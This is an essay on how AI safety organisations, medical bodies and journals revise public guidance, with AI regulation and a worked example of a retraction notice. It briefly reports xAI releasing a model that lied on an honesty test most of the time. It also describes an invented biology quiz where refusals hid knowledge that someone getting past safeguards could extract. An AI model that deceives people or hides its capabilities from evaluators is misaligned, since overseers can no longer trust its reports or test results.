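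The company then partly reversed itself again. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. In August OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2, so that anyone could download and modify them. Before the release, it had trained a version to be dangerous to see how much harm others could do with it, and had concluded that the risk stayed below its own threshold. Altman had delayed the release for more tests because a company cannot take weights back once people have copied them. Any future reversal would therefore affect only new releases.

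In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older view, in which AGI would arrive in one sudden jump and companies had to treat weak systems as if they were far more dangerous than they seemed. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left the company in late 2024, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He said the staged release was an early example of the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommends, with lessons shared at each step, and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden jump. He added that security experts had thanked the company for it. He also argued that the caution was not shown to be excessive, given what people knew at the time, just because the model later proved harmless.

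Brundage's account fits the sequence of events better, since a company that thought GPT-2 was too dangerous would probably not have released all of it within nine months. He also feared that the new version of the story would make people demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could act on a concern. CSPI's histories of its work on trans fats left out its old position, whereas OpenAI still mentioned its old decision but changed the reason for it. OpenAI's change is harder for an outsider to notice because the dates and facts are correct.

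### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes public

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build advanced AI, and within a few years came to see such AI as a grave danger. MIRI then spent most of two decades on the mathematics of making it safe. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most new results private by default. He argued that ideas for making AI safe might also help others make it more powerful, and that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

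Two years later MIRI reported that its main line of private research had largely failed. The announcement was candid, but other researchers could learn little from the failure because they had never seen the work.

In January 2024 MIRI said it would now prioritize policy first, public communication second and research third. Its leaders thought the field was progressing far too slowly to solve the problem in time. They had also been surprised in 2023 by how willing the public and policymakers were to discuss the danger. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt work on AI more capable than people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

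MIRI announced each of these changes, named what it was giving up and gave reasons, including its own failure. But its new message is harder to revise than its old research was, because an organisation that has told the world that everyone will die can't easily announce that the chance has fallen to a third. The changes also left supporters who had joined for the mathematics backing a campaign.

### Whether AI safety advocates cry wolf

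Critics of the field often treat such reversals as part of a pattern of false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose said at a New York Times event in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

One defender of the field asked people on Twitter for examples of failed predictions of catastrophe. Nobody sent a specific prediction whose date had passed. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, most of them probably sympathetic, so the search was far from thorough. But critics who accuse the field of crying wolf have a strong motive to quote such predictions, and the prominent accusations she checked didn't quote any. Geoffrey Hinton, whom some critics accuse of crying wolf, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

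Critics can point to a 2023 proposal from the Future Society, a policy nonprofit, for strict rules on a class of models that it said could threaten human existence. The class began at 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations in training, which a freely available Meta model had already exceeded. The public can hardly be expected to distinguish such a proposal from a prediction of disaster when it describes the models as a possible threat to everyone. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, so he can't be wrong about them, but his warnings are also hard to test.

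A single false alarm is almost no evidence against an adviser, but the critics are right that a long series of them adds up. Suppose an observer thinks an adviser is equally likely to be careful, with warnings that come true 10% of the time, or alarmist, with warnings that come true 1% of the time. After one warning and no disaster, the observer's belief that the adviser is careful should fall from 50% to about 48%. After ten separate warnings and no disasters, it should fall to about 28%. Precautions complicate this, because they can make a sound warning look like a false alarm. Programmers prevented many of the failures that people had feared from the "millennium bug" in 2000, and the public remembers it as a panic.

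The same defender thought the field could fairly be accused of crying wolf if AI able to overpower humanity had not appeared within about ten years, and she wanted advocates to stress their uncertainty. Another commenter replied that hedged language doesn't produce urgent political action, and that only technical experts would mind overconfidence. The vaccine experiments count against the claim about experts, because ordinary people lost more trust when an adviser who proved wrong had been confident.

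### The record on AI progress

A stronger reply from advocates is that they foresaw how fast AI would improve when most people did not. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

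Todd included his own forecasting errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September of that year. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, by December 2027. By Todd's account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers from December 2024, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054.

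*AI 2027* turned out to be one of the most accurate forecasts, although newspapers had reported a retreat from it in January. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. Todd put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

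Other scorings are more favorable to forecasters in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has based its strategy on the expectation of fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to score. But his largest misses make him look bad, so he doesn't seem to have chosen the forecasts to flatter himself.

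A good record of predicting AI capabilities is only indirect evidence that someone's predictions about danger are right. Someone can be right that AI will soon do most research and wrong that it will turn on people. A good record also doesn't show that the field has made AI safer. When a journalist who had dismissed AI risk in 2015 wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong, one reader agreed that the advocates had been right about the technology but doubted that their work had changed much.

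That journalist is the clearest example of accuracy restoring credibility. He had thought that a small group with speculative arguments was probably mistaken, and he changed his mind because its bet on AI proved right. Under Woodard's test, his change of mind counts for somewhat less because he now works for a funder of AI safety. His explanation is still informative, because he cited the field's predictions and didn't mention how well it handles its errors.

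### Accuracy and openness compared

| Change | Announced it | Named the old position | Gave a reason | Said what applies now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours after FTX, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours on AI companies, 2024 | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours' focus on AI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| *AI 2027*, later dates, 2025–26 | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
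| *AI 2027*, earlier dates, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI becomes less open, 2019–23 | Piecemeal | Only in 2023 | Yes | In part |
| OpenAI releases weights again, 2025 | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's turn to campaigning, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody appears to have measured trust in any of these organisations before and after the changes, so the table can't show whether openness preserved it. The forecasts suggest that openness has a limited effect on trust while the outcome is unknown. By January 2026 *AI 2027* had explained its changes more fully than most forecasters do, but the press still treated the later dates as a climbdown. By November its credibility depended much more on what AI could do than on the wording of its updates.

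The case also shows that an honest revision can make a forecast less accurate. If AI does automate its own research in 2027, the original date will have been better than the revised one, even though titotal's corrections to the model were sound. An audience that rewards only accuracy would then penalise the forecasters for accepting those corrections.

Yet forecasters can't build a good record unless others can check their predictions. *AI 2027* was easy for journalists to attack because it was full of dates and figures, but these also let Todd show how well it had done. OpenAI's successive positions on openness contain few testable claims. One exception is Sutskever's prediction that open release would soon look obviously unwise, which his former company contradicted within two and a half years.

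Career advice is even harder to score, because nobody can see what would have happened if a reader had turned down a job at OpenAI. MIRI's central warning is the extreme case, because nobody will survive to recognize that it was right if it is correct and people ignore it, and governments will never learn whether it was true if they heed it. Readers of such advice have to judge the adviser largely by its reasoning and by how it has handled its earlier mistakes.

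## Rules for revising public guidance

Most organisations in the case histories decided how to announce a change only once they had one to announce, when they often had reasons to play it down. Medical societies and journal editors have written their rules in advance. Since 2025, lawmakers have also written such rules for the companies that build the largest AI models.

### Expiry dates and graded advice in medicine

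According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, its policy statements and clinical reports retire automatically five years after publication unless someone reaffirms or revises them. It also requires authors to review policy statements after three years. Advice lapses if nobody acts, whereas on most websites it would stay up.

Regular review takes a lot of work. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes more than 60 policies a year, and each can take up to two years to write and often goes to 30 or 40 reviewers. A review also can't supply missing evidence. Nobody had tested early peanut eating in a trial until 2015, so a 2005 review of the old peanut advice would have had little evidence to consider. And when a statement expires automatically without an explanation, it is a kind of quiet reversal, because a parent can't tell whether the advice was wrong or the authors ran out of time.

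Many guideline panels grade their advice using the GRADE system. A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly all patients, and a conditional one when the balance is closer or depends on what the patient values. The panel separately rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In the system's early years, "high" meant that further research was very unlikely to change the panel's confidence in the result, so doctors could also use the rating to judge how likely the advice was to last.

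The panel behind a living guideline keeps searching for new studies and reopens a single recommendation when a result could change its direction or strength, instead of waiting for a fixed review date. The WHO's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs conditionally recommended against remdesivir for hospital patients in November 2020. In April 2022 it conditionally recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of ending up in hospital. Doctors had known the first recommendation was tentative because it was labelled conditional. But the panel can never disband, so few small organisations could manage all of their advice this way.

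### Retraction notices

Journals have the most detailed rules on what to tell readers about a withdrawal. Under the 2019 guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, a retraction notice should be free to read, identify who is retracting the article, give the reason, and avoid inflammatory language. If the main findings are still reliable, the editor should publish a correction instead.

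COPE revised its retraction guidelines in 2025, mainly because of companies that sell fake papers. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that editors should still publish a notice as soon as possible once they are convinced a paper is unreliable. The new version lists circumstances that should not delay the notice, including uncooperative authors and an unfinished investigation by the author's university. The 2019 version had given a pending investigation as a reason not to retract. Editors may now also name the outsider who spotted the problem, with that person's permission.

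COPE set no deadline because investigations vary so much in length. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many flawed papers, considers this too vague and thinks a notice should follow within weeks of the decision. Many notices take months to appear. COPE partly addresses delays with the "expression of concern", which warns readers of a credible problem during the investigation. Editors should publish one if the investigation is likely to take several months.

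Editors don't have to follow any of this. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complains that some notices contain nothing beyond the fact that a paper has been retracted. EASE, an association of science editors, offers a form with tick boxes for who is retracting the paper, the reason and any earlier corrections, which makes omissions visible. The reason also matters for related work, which researchers avoided after fraud but not, on average, after honest mistakes.

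### What AI law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

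New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same wording and also allows thirty days. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's regulator can add publication requirements, so it may be able to define "material".

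The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to include a changelog with "any update" to their framework, giving a version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
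|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Changes covered | Material | Material | All |
| Must give a reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must describe what changed | No | No | Yes |
| Who sees it, and when | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |

The state laws don't require a company to restate its old advice. It can publish its new framework with a paragraph of justification and let readers find the differences themselves, as the makers of most updated medical guidelines did. It also seems free to work under the new framework for up to 30 days before outsiders see it. The EU requires fuller and faster notice, but only to a regulator. Under the EU's rules, developers need to publish only a summary of their frameworks and updates, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

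SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that invented a scientific reason for a commercial decision might therefore break the law. This rule goes further than the four marks of openness.

None of these rules would have covered most of the reversals in AI safety. New York exempts companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Career advisers, forecasters and research groups have no such duties either.

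Even Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause may have fallen outside SB 53's rule on modifications. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which people had relied on, remained voluntary. On this account, the rule did not require Anthropic to explain changes to the RSP, though it did explain version 3.0 at length.

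### Changelogs, mistakes pages and outside trackers

A changelog is useful only if its writer judges well which changes matter. In April 2025 OpenAI published version 2 of its safety framework with a list of changes. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety there, told Fortune (2025) that he was glad to see an update. On social media, he criticised OpenAI for "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use. Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the list of changes was incomplete.

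COPE avoids that problem by keeping a dated record of every edit to its web page on retractions, even a change to the capital letters in a title. Readers can miss a change only if the list bores them into skimming.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded long before he worked on the RSP, keeps a public page of its mistakes. The April 2024 version, still online with a link to its replacement, lists 11 major issues and 29 smaller ones going back to 2006 (GiveWell, 2024). Each major entry gives the dates, how GiveWell fell short and what it has done since. One describes a reversal on rating charities from zero to three stars, which GiveWell began doing in July 2009 because readers had asked for a simple verdict. In 2010 it decided to drop the stars because they misled people about its views.

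GiveWell has also written to the people affected. In 2007 its founders promoted it on blogs without properly disclosing who they were, and GiveWell told every existing donor about this. When it used some donors' email addresses for a Facebook marketing tool in 2020, it notified those donors. Other charities, including Giving Green in *Our Mistakes* (2022), have copied the idea of a mistakes page. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, warns that its own page is not exhaustive and advises readers to also look directly at its work.

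Outsiders can detect some of the policy changes that organisations don't announce. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a site called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and recorded which requests they refused. From this they could detect unannounced changes in company policy. Outsiders may therefore notice when a company relaxes a rule about its model's behaviour, even if it never edits its published policy.

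Trackers can also show that a change is widespread. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Two dated versions of a company's own policy are harder for it to dismiss than the institute's grades, which it can call partisan because the institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI.

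### Rules for giving advice

Nobody has tested a full set of revision rules on an AI safety organisation. The evidence for each of the eight rules below comes from experiments and cases that bear on part of that rule. Four of the rules apply before anything has gone wrong.

An adviser should say how confident it is and what evidence would trigger a change in its advice. An evaluation group might write that it is about 80% sure a test detects a dangerous ability, and that it will withdraw the test if two independent teams find models that have the ability but pass the test as harmless. Experiments give fairly good support for stating uncertainty, preferably as a range. No experiment has tested the effect of stating triggers, but doing so should help people tell a change that follows the evidence from one that follows pressure. Advice given this way persuades fewer people at first. Triggers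 are also hard to write, as Anthropic found when its models reached thresholds that turned out to be vague.

Organisations should label each statement as a prediction, a recommendation or a promise. "We expect", "we recommend" and "we will" are enough, as long as the writer uses them consistently. The evidence for this is indirect. People judged leaders more harshly for abandoning moral positions than practical ones, and much of the dispute over the RSP was about which parts were promises. An organisation that labels its statements may lose supporters who had hoped for a firmer commitment. A cautious lawyer may also change every "we will" to "we intend to", though readers would then at least know how little the organisation was promising. Each promise should also name someone outside the organisation who can release it from the promise, so that it cannot make that decision alone.

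An escape clause should appear next to the promise it limits. Anthropic's was in a footnote, and readers of the British antibiotics experiment overlooked a warning even in the main text. Some companies have relied on exceptions that outsiders did not find in the text at all. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity without all the safeguards that critics thought this rating required. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

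These cases are good evidence that hiding the exceptions to a promise causes trouble, but not that stating them openly preserves trust. Some readers will reasonably conclude that a promise is weaker when its exceptions are listed beside it.

Organisations should date every version and keep the old ones online. This takes little money or effort, though it makes critics' work easier. Each old page needs a notice like GiveWell's at the top, with a link to the current version, or people will share it as current advice. Archiving makes changes easier to find, and it would have made CSPI's early support for trans fats much harder to leave out of its history. There is no evidence that audiences trust an organisation more because it has an archive, and most will never open it.

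### Rules for changing advice

An organisation that would benefit from a change to its guidance should announce the change before it benefits. A developer could set a notice period, promising that a weaker standard won't apply to any model released within 90 days of the announcement, while a stricter one applies at once. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. Under a 90-day rule, the company would have had to meet the old standard or delay the release.

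The argument for this rule is stronger than the data. Woodard argues that outsiders have good reason to discount a change of mind that benefits the person who makes it. Scientists who reported their own errors lost no citations, but most of them were probably honest in the first place. The rule could be a heavy burden, because a company might spend three months meeting a standard it had good reason to think useless while its competitors carried on.

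When the old advice is hurting people, an adviser should publish the revision as soon as it is convinced the advice is wrong, as COPE asks of editors. If it only suspects a problem, it can put an expression of concern at the top of the page. The survey about a fictional Researcher X suggests this does little harm, as long as a proper investigation follows.

The notice should include the old advice and identify who is likely to have relied on it. The evidence for this rule is mixed. Naming the old advice reminds people of the error, and such reminders lowered ratings of health authorities in the American pandemic experiment, so leaving it out might protect an adviser's ratings in the short term. But people who missed the change may go on following the old advice, and critics may reveal the error later, as happened to the WHO over airborne spread. The rule therefore rests mainly on the adviser's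 duty to its audience, and on the advantage an adviser has in convincing people who hold a view it once shared.

The adviser should also write directly to the people it knows relied on the old advice. There is almost no evidence that this builds trust. There is better evidence that publishing the change isn't enough, since Finnish maternity clinics often still recommended side sleeping after the guidelines had changed. An evaluation group with a dozen clients can easily email them all. A career adviser can't find everyone who read an article, but it can offer readers an alert when the article changes and write to the people it advised one to one.

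Finally, the organisation should let an outsider check its reason for the change. Suppose that half of the organisations citing new evidence are telling the truth, and that a reviewer catches 60% of false reasons. Of 100 organisations, 50 truthful and 20 untruthful ones would pass, so an observer's confidence in a reason that passes should rise from 50% to 71%. If the reviewer depends on the organisation for work and catches only 10%, confidence rises to just 53%, so almost all of the benefit comes from the reviewer's independence.

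The citation records support the assumption that the true cause matters to other people in the field. No study has tested whether the public cares about a reviewer's approval. Review also takes time and money, and Karnofsky says few suitable reviewers exist for AI companies. Gallagher argues that auditors are of little use if companies write the rules themselves, and points to financial auditing, where a separate body writes the accounting standards.

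A small organisation can start at lower cost by using its own staff. GiveWell asked one of its analysts to find as many problems as possible with the case for its top-ranked charity. *Revisiting the case for insecticide-treated nets (ITNs)* explains that GiveWell had committed to publishing the whole list with its replies. An employee is less independent than an outsider, but the promise to publish everything the analyst found made it harder for GiveWell to hide bad news.

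### Which changes deserve a notice

Nearly every rule about revisions depends on a word like "material", and the organisation making the change usually decides what that word means. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations still applied, and later said that it had done additional ones.

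An organisation should publish a full notice of a change if someone who had followed the old guidance would act differently on learning of it, or would now have less protection than they were promised.

| Effect of the change | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who relied on the old version would act differently or is less protected | A full notice, sent directly to known users | Anthropic's wider escape clause, October 2024 |
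| The meaning changes, but nobody needs to act | A line in a dated changelog | A forecast that moves by a month or two |
| Only the wording changes | Nothing, but keep the old version | NICE's recommendations rewritten for style |

Forecasters could set a threshold in advance, such as issuing a notice whenever the median date moves by a year or more. The AI Futures Project's shift of a year and a half in April 2026 would have required a notice, while its slight change in August would have gone into the log.

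An organisation's staff will still be tempted to call a change small. If two of them disagree about whether it matters, the organisation should publish a notice of the change, because outsiders would probably disagree too. It should also compare its guidance with the version from a year earlier, since a dozen small edits can add up to a reversal even if none of them required a notice on its own.

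### Objections

The most serious objection is that strict rules will make organisations say less. A group that has to write to every user when it withdraws advice may prefer to give none, and it may avoid making promises it could later break. Trackers add to this pressure because the companies with the clearest policies are the easiest to criticise. Anthropic's thin compliance document suggests that the effect is real, since the company kept its detailed commitments out of its framework once the law made one binding.

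To discourage organisations from publishing less, the rules should make honest revision easy. Changing a prediction should require only a one-line log entry, with the full procedure reserved for promises. Critics can help by judging companies on what their policies contain as well as on whether they follow them, so that companies get no credit for keeping an empty policy. Some organisations will still publish less, which is a loss if their advice would have been good, though people are sometimes better off without a promise that nobody means to keep.

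Others worry that constant notices will confuse people, and the research on contradictory nutrition news partly supports this. But the 2022 government survey linked distrust much more clearly to disagreement among experts than to changing advice, and two undated versions of the same guidance look a lot like disagreement. Organisations can issue fewer notices by grouping smaller changes, as the AI Futures Project does in its quarterly updates, but they should not hold back an urgent warning for the next batch.

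Small changes need no announcement, and the table allows for this. But people disagree about which changes are small, as they did over Anthropic's security standard. Many such arguments are easy to settle with an archive, since readers who distrust the organisation's judgement can compare the versions themselves.

Some safety information is too dangerous to publish. If an evaluation group found that a filter failed to stop requests about a particular pathogen, a full explanation might help people get past the filter. SB 53 has a workable rule for this. A developer may cut material from a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Under the EU code, the regulator receives the unredacted text.

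When part of the reason for a revision is secret, advisers can say so and name the reviewer who has seen it. The instruction itself should almost never be secret, because people can stop using a faulty filter without knowing exactly how it fails.

### A notice written badly and well

Suppose that Northlight, an invented evaluation group, publishes a quick biology quiz for AI models. Its guide tells developers that they can skip a long trial with expert biologists if a model scores below 20%. Northlight then discovers that its scoring program counted refusals as wrong answers. A model that knew the answers but declined to give them therefore looked ignorant, although somebody who got past its safeguards might obtain them all. A poor notice might read:

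> We have refined our approach to biological screening because of emerging evidence. Our latest guide encourages developers to consider a range of AI evaluation methods suited to their needs. We thank our partners for their support.

Here is a better one:

> **We have withdrawn our advice to skip expert trials after a low quiz score.** This notice, dated 14 September 2026, replaces section 4 of our screening guide, version 1.3 (12 March 2026), which is still in our archive. We told developers that they could skip the expert biology trial if a model scored below 20% on our quiz. That advice was wrong, and a low score is not a reason to skip the trial. Our scoring program counted refusals as wrong answers, and we did not check for this before publishing. We ask developers who have already skipped the trial to run it now and to keep their biology safeguards switched on until they have the result.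 We know of three developers in this position and wrote to them on 8 September. We ask any others to contact us. We have rescored six models that had been below 20%, and two of them are now above it. A biologist at another institution, who had no part in designing the quiz, has repeated our rescoring and published her report. We are sure about the error but don't know how many other models it affects. A score above 20% is still a good reason to run the trial. We are not naming the two models until their developers have finished their trials.

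The poor notice announces an update but has none of the other marks of an open reversal. A developer who had skipped the trial would not learn that anything was wrong. The phrase "emerging evidence" is also misleading, because the fault was in Northlight's own program from the start. Anyone who later found the bug could accuse Northlight of hiding it as well as making it.

The better notice puts the withdrawal in the headline, since many people will see only that in an email or a search result. It puts instructions for developers before the explanation of what happened. It also identifies which part of the advice still holds, so that nobody discards high scores along with low ones.

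Admitting that it counted refusals as wrong answers will probably make Northlight look less competent, because the mistake was easy to avoid, but much less so than if others had exposed the error first.

Northlight wrote to the three developers six days before it told the public, which gave them time to strengthen their safeguards before anyone else learned that a model with a low score might still be capable. For the same reason, it has published the number of affected models but not their names. The outside biologist has seen the names, so readers don't have to take Northlight's word that only two were affected.
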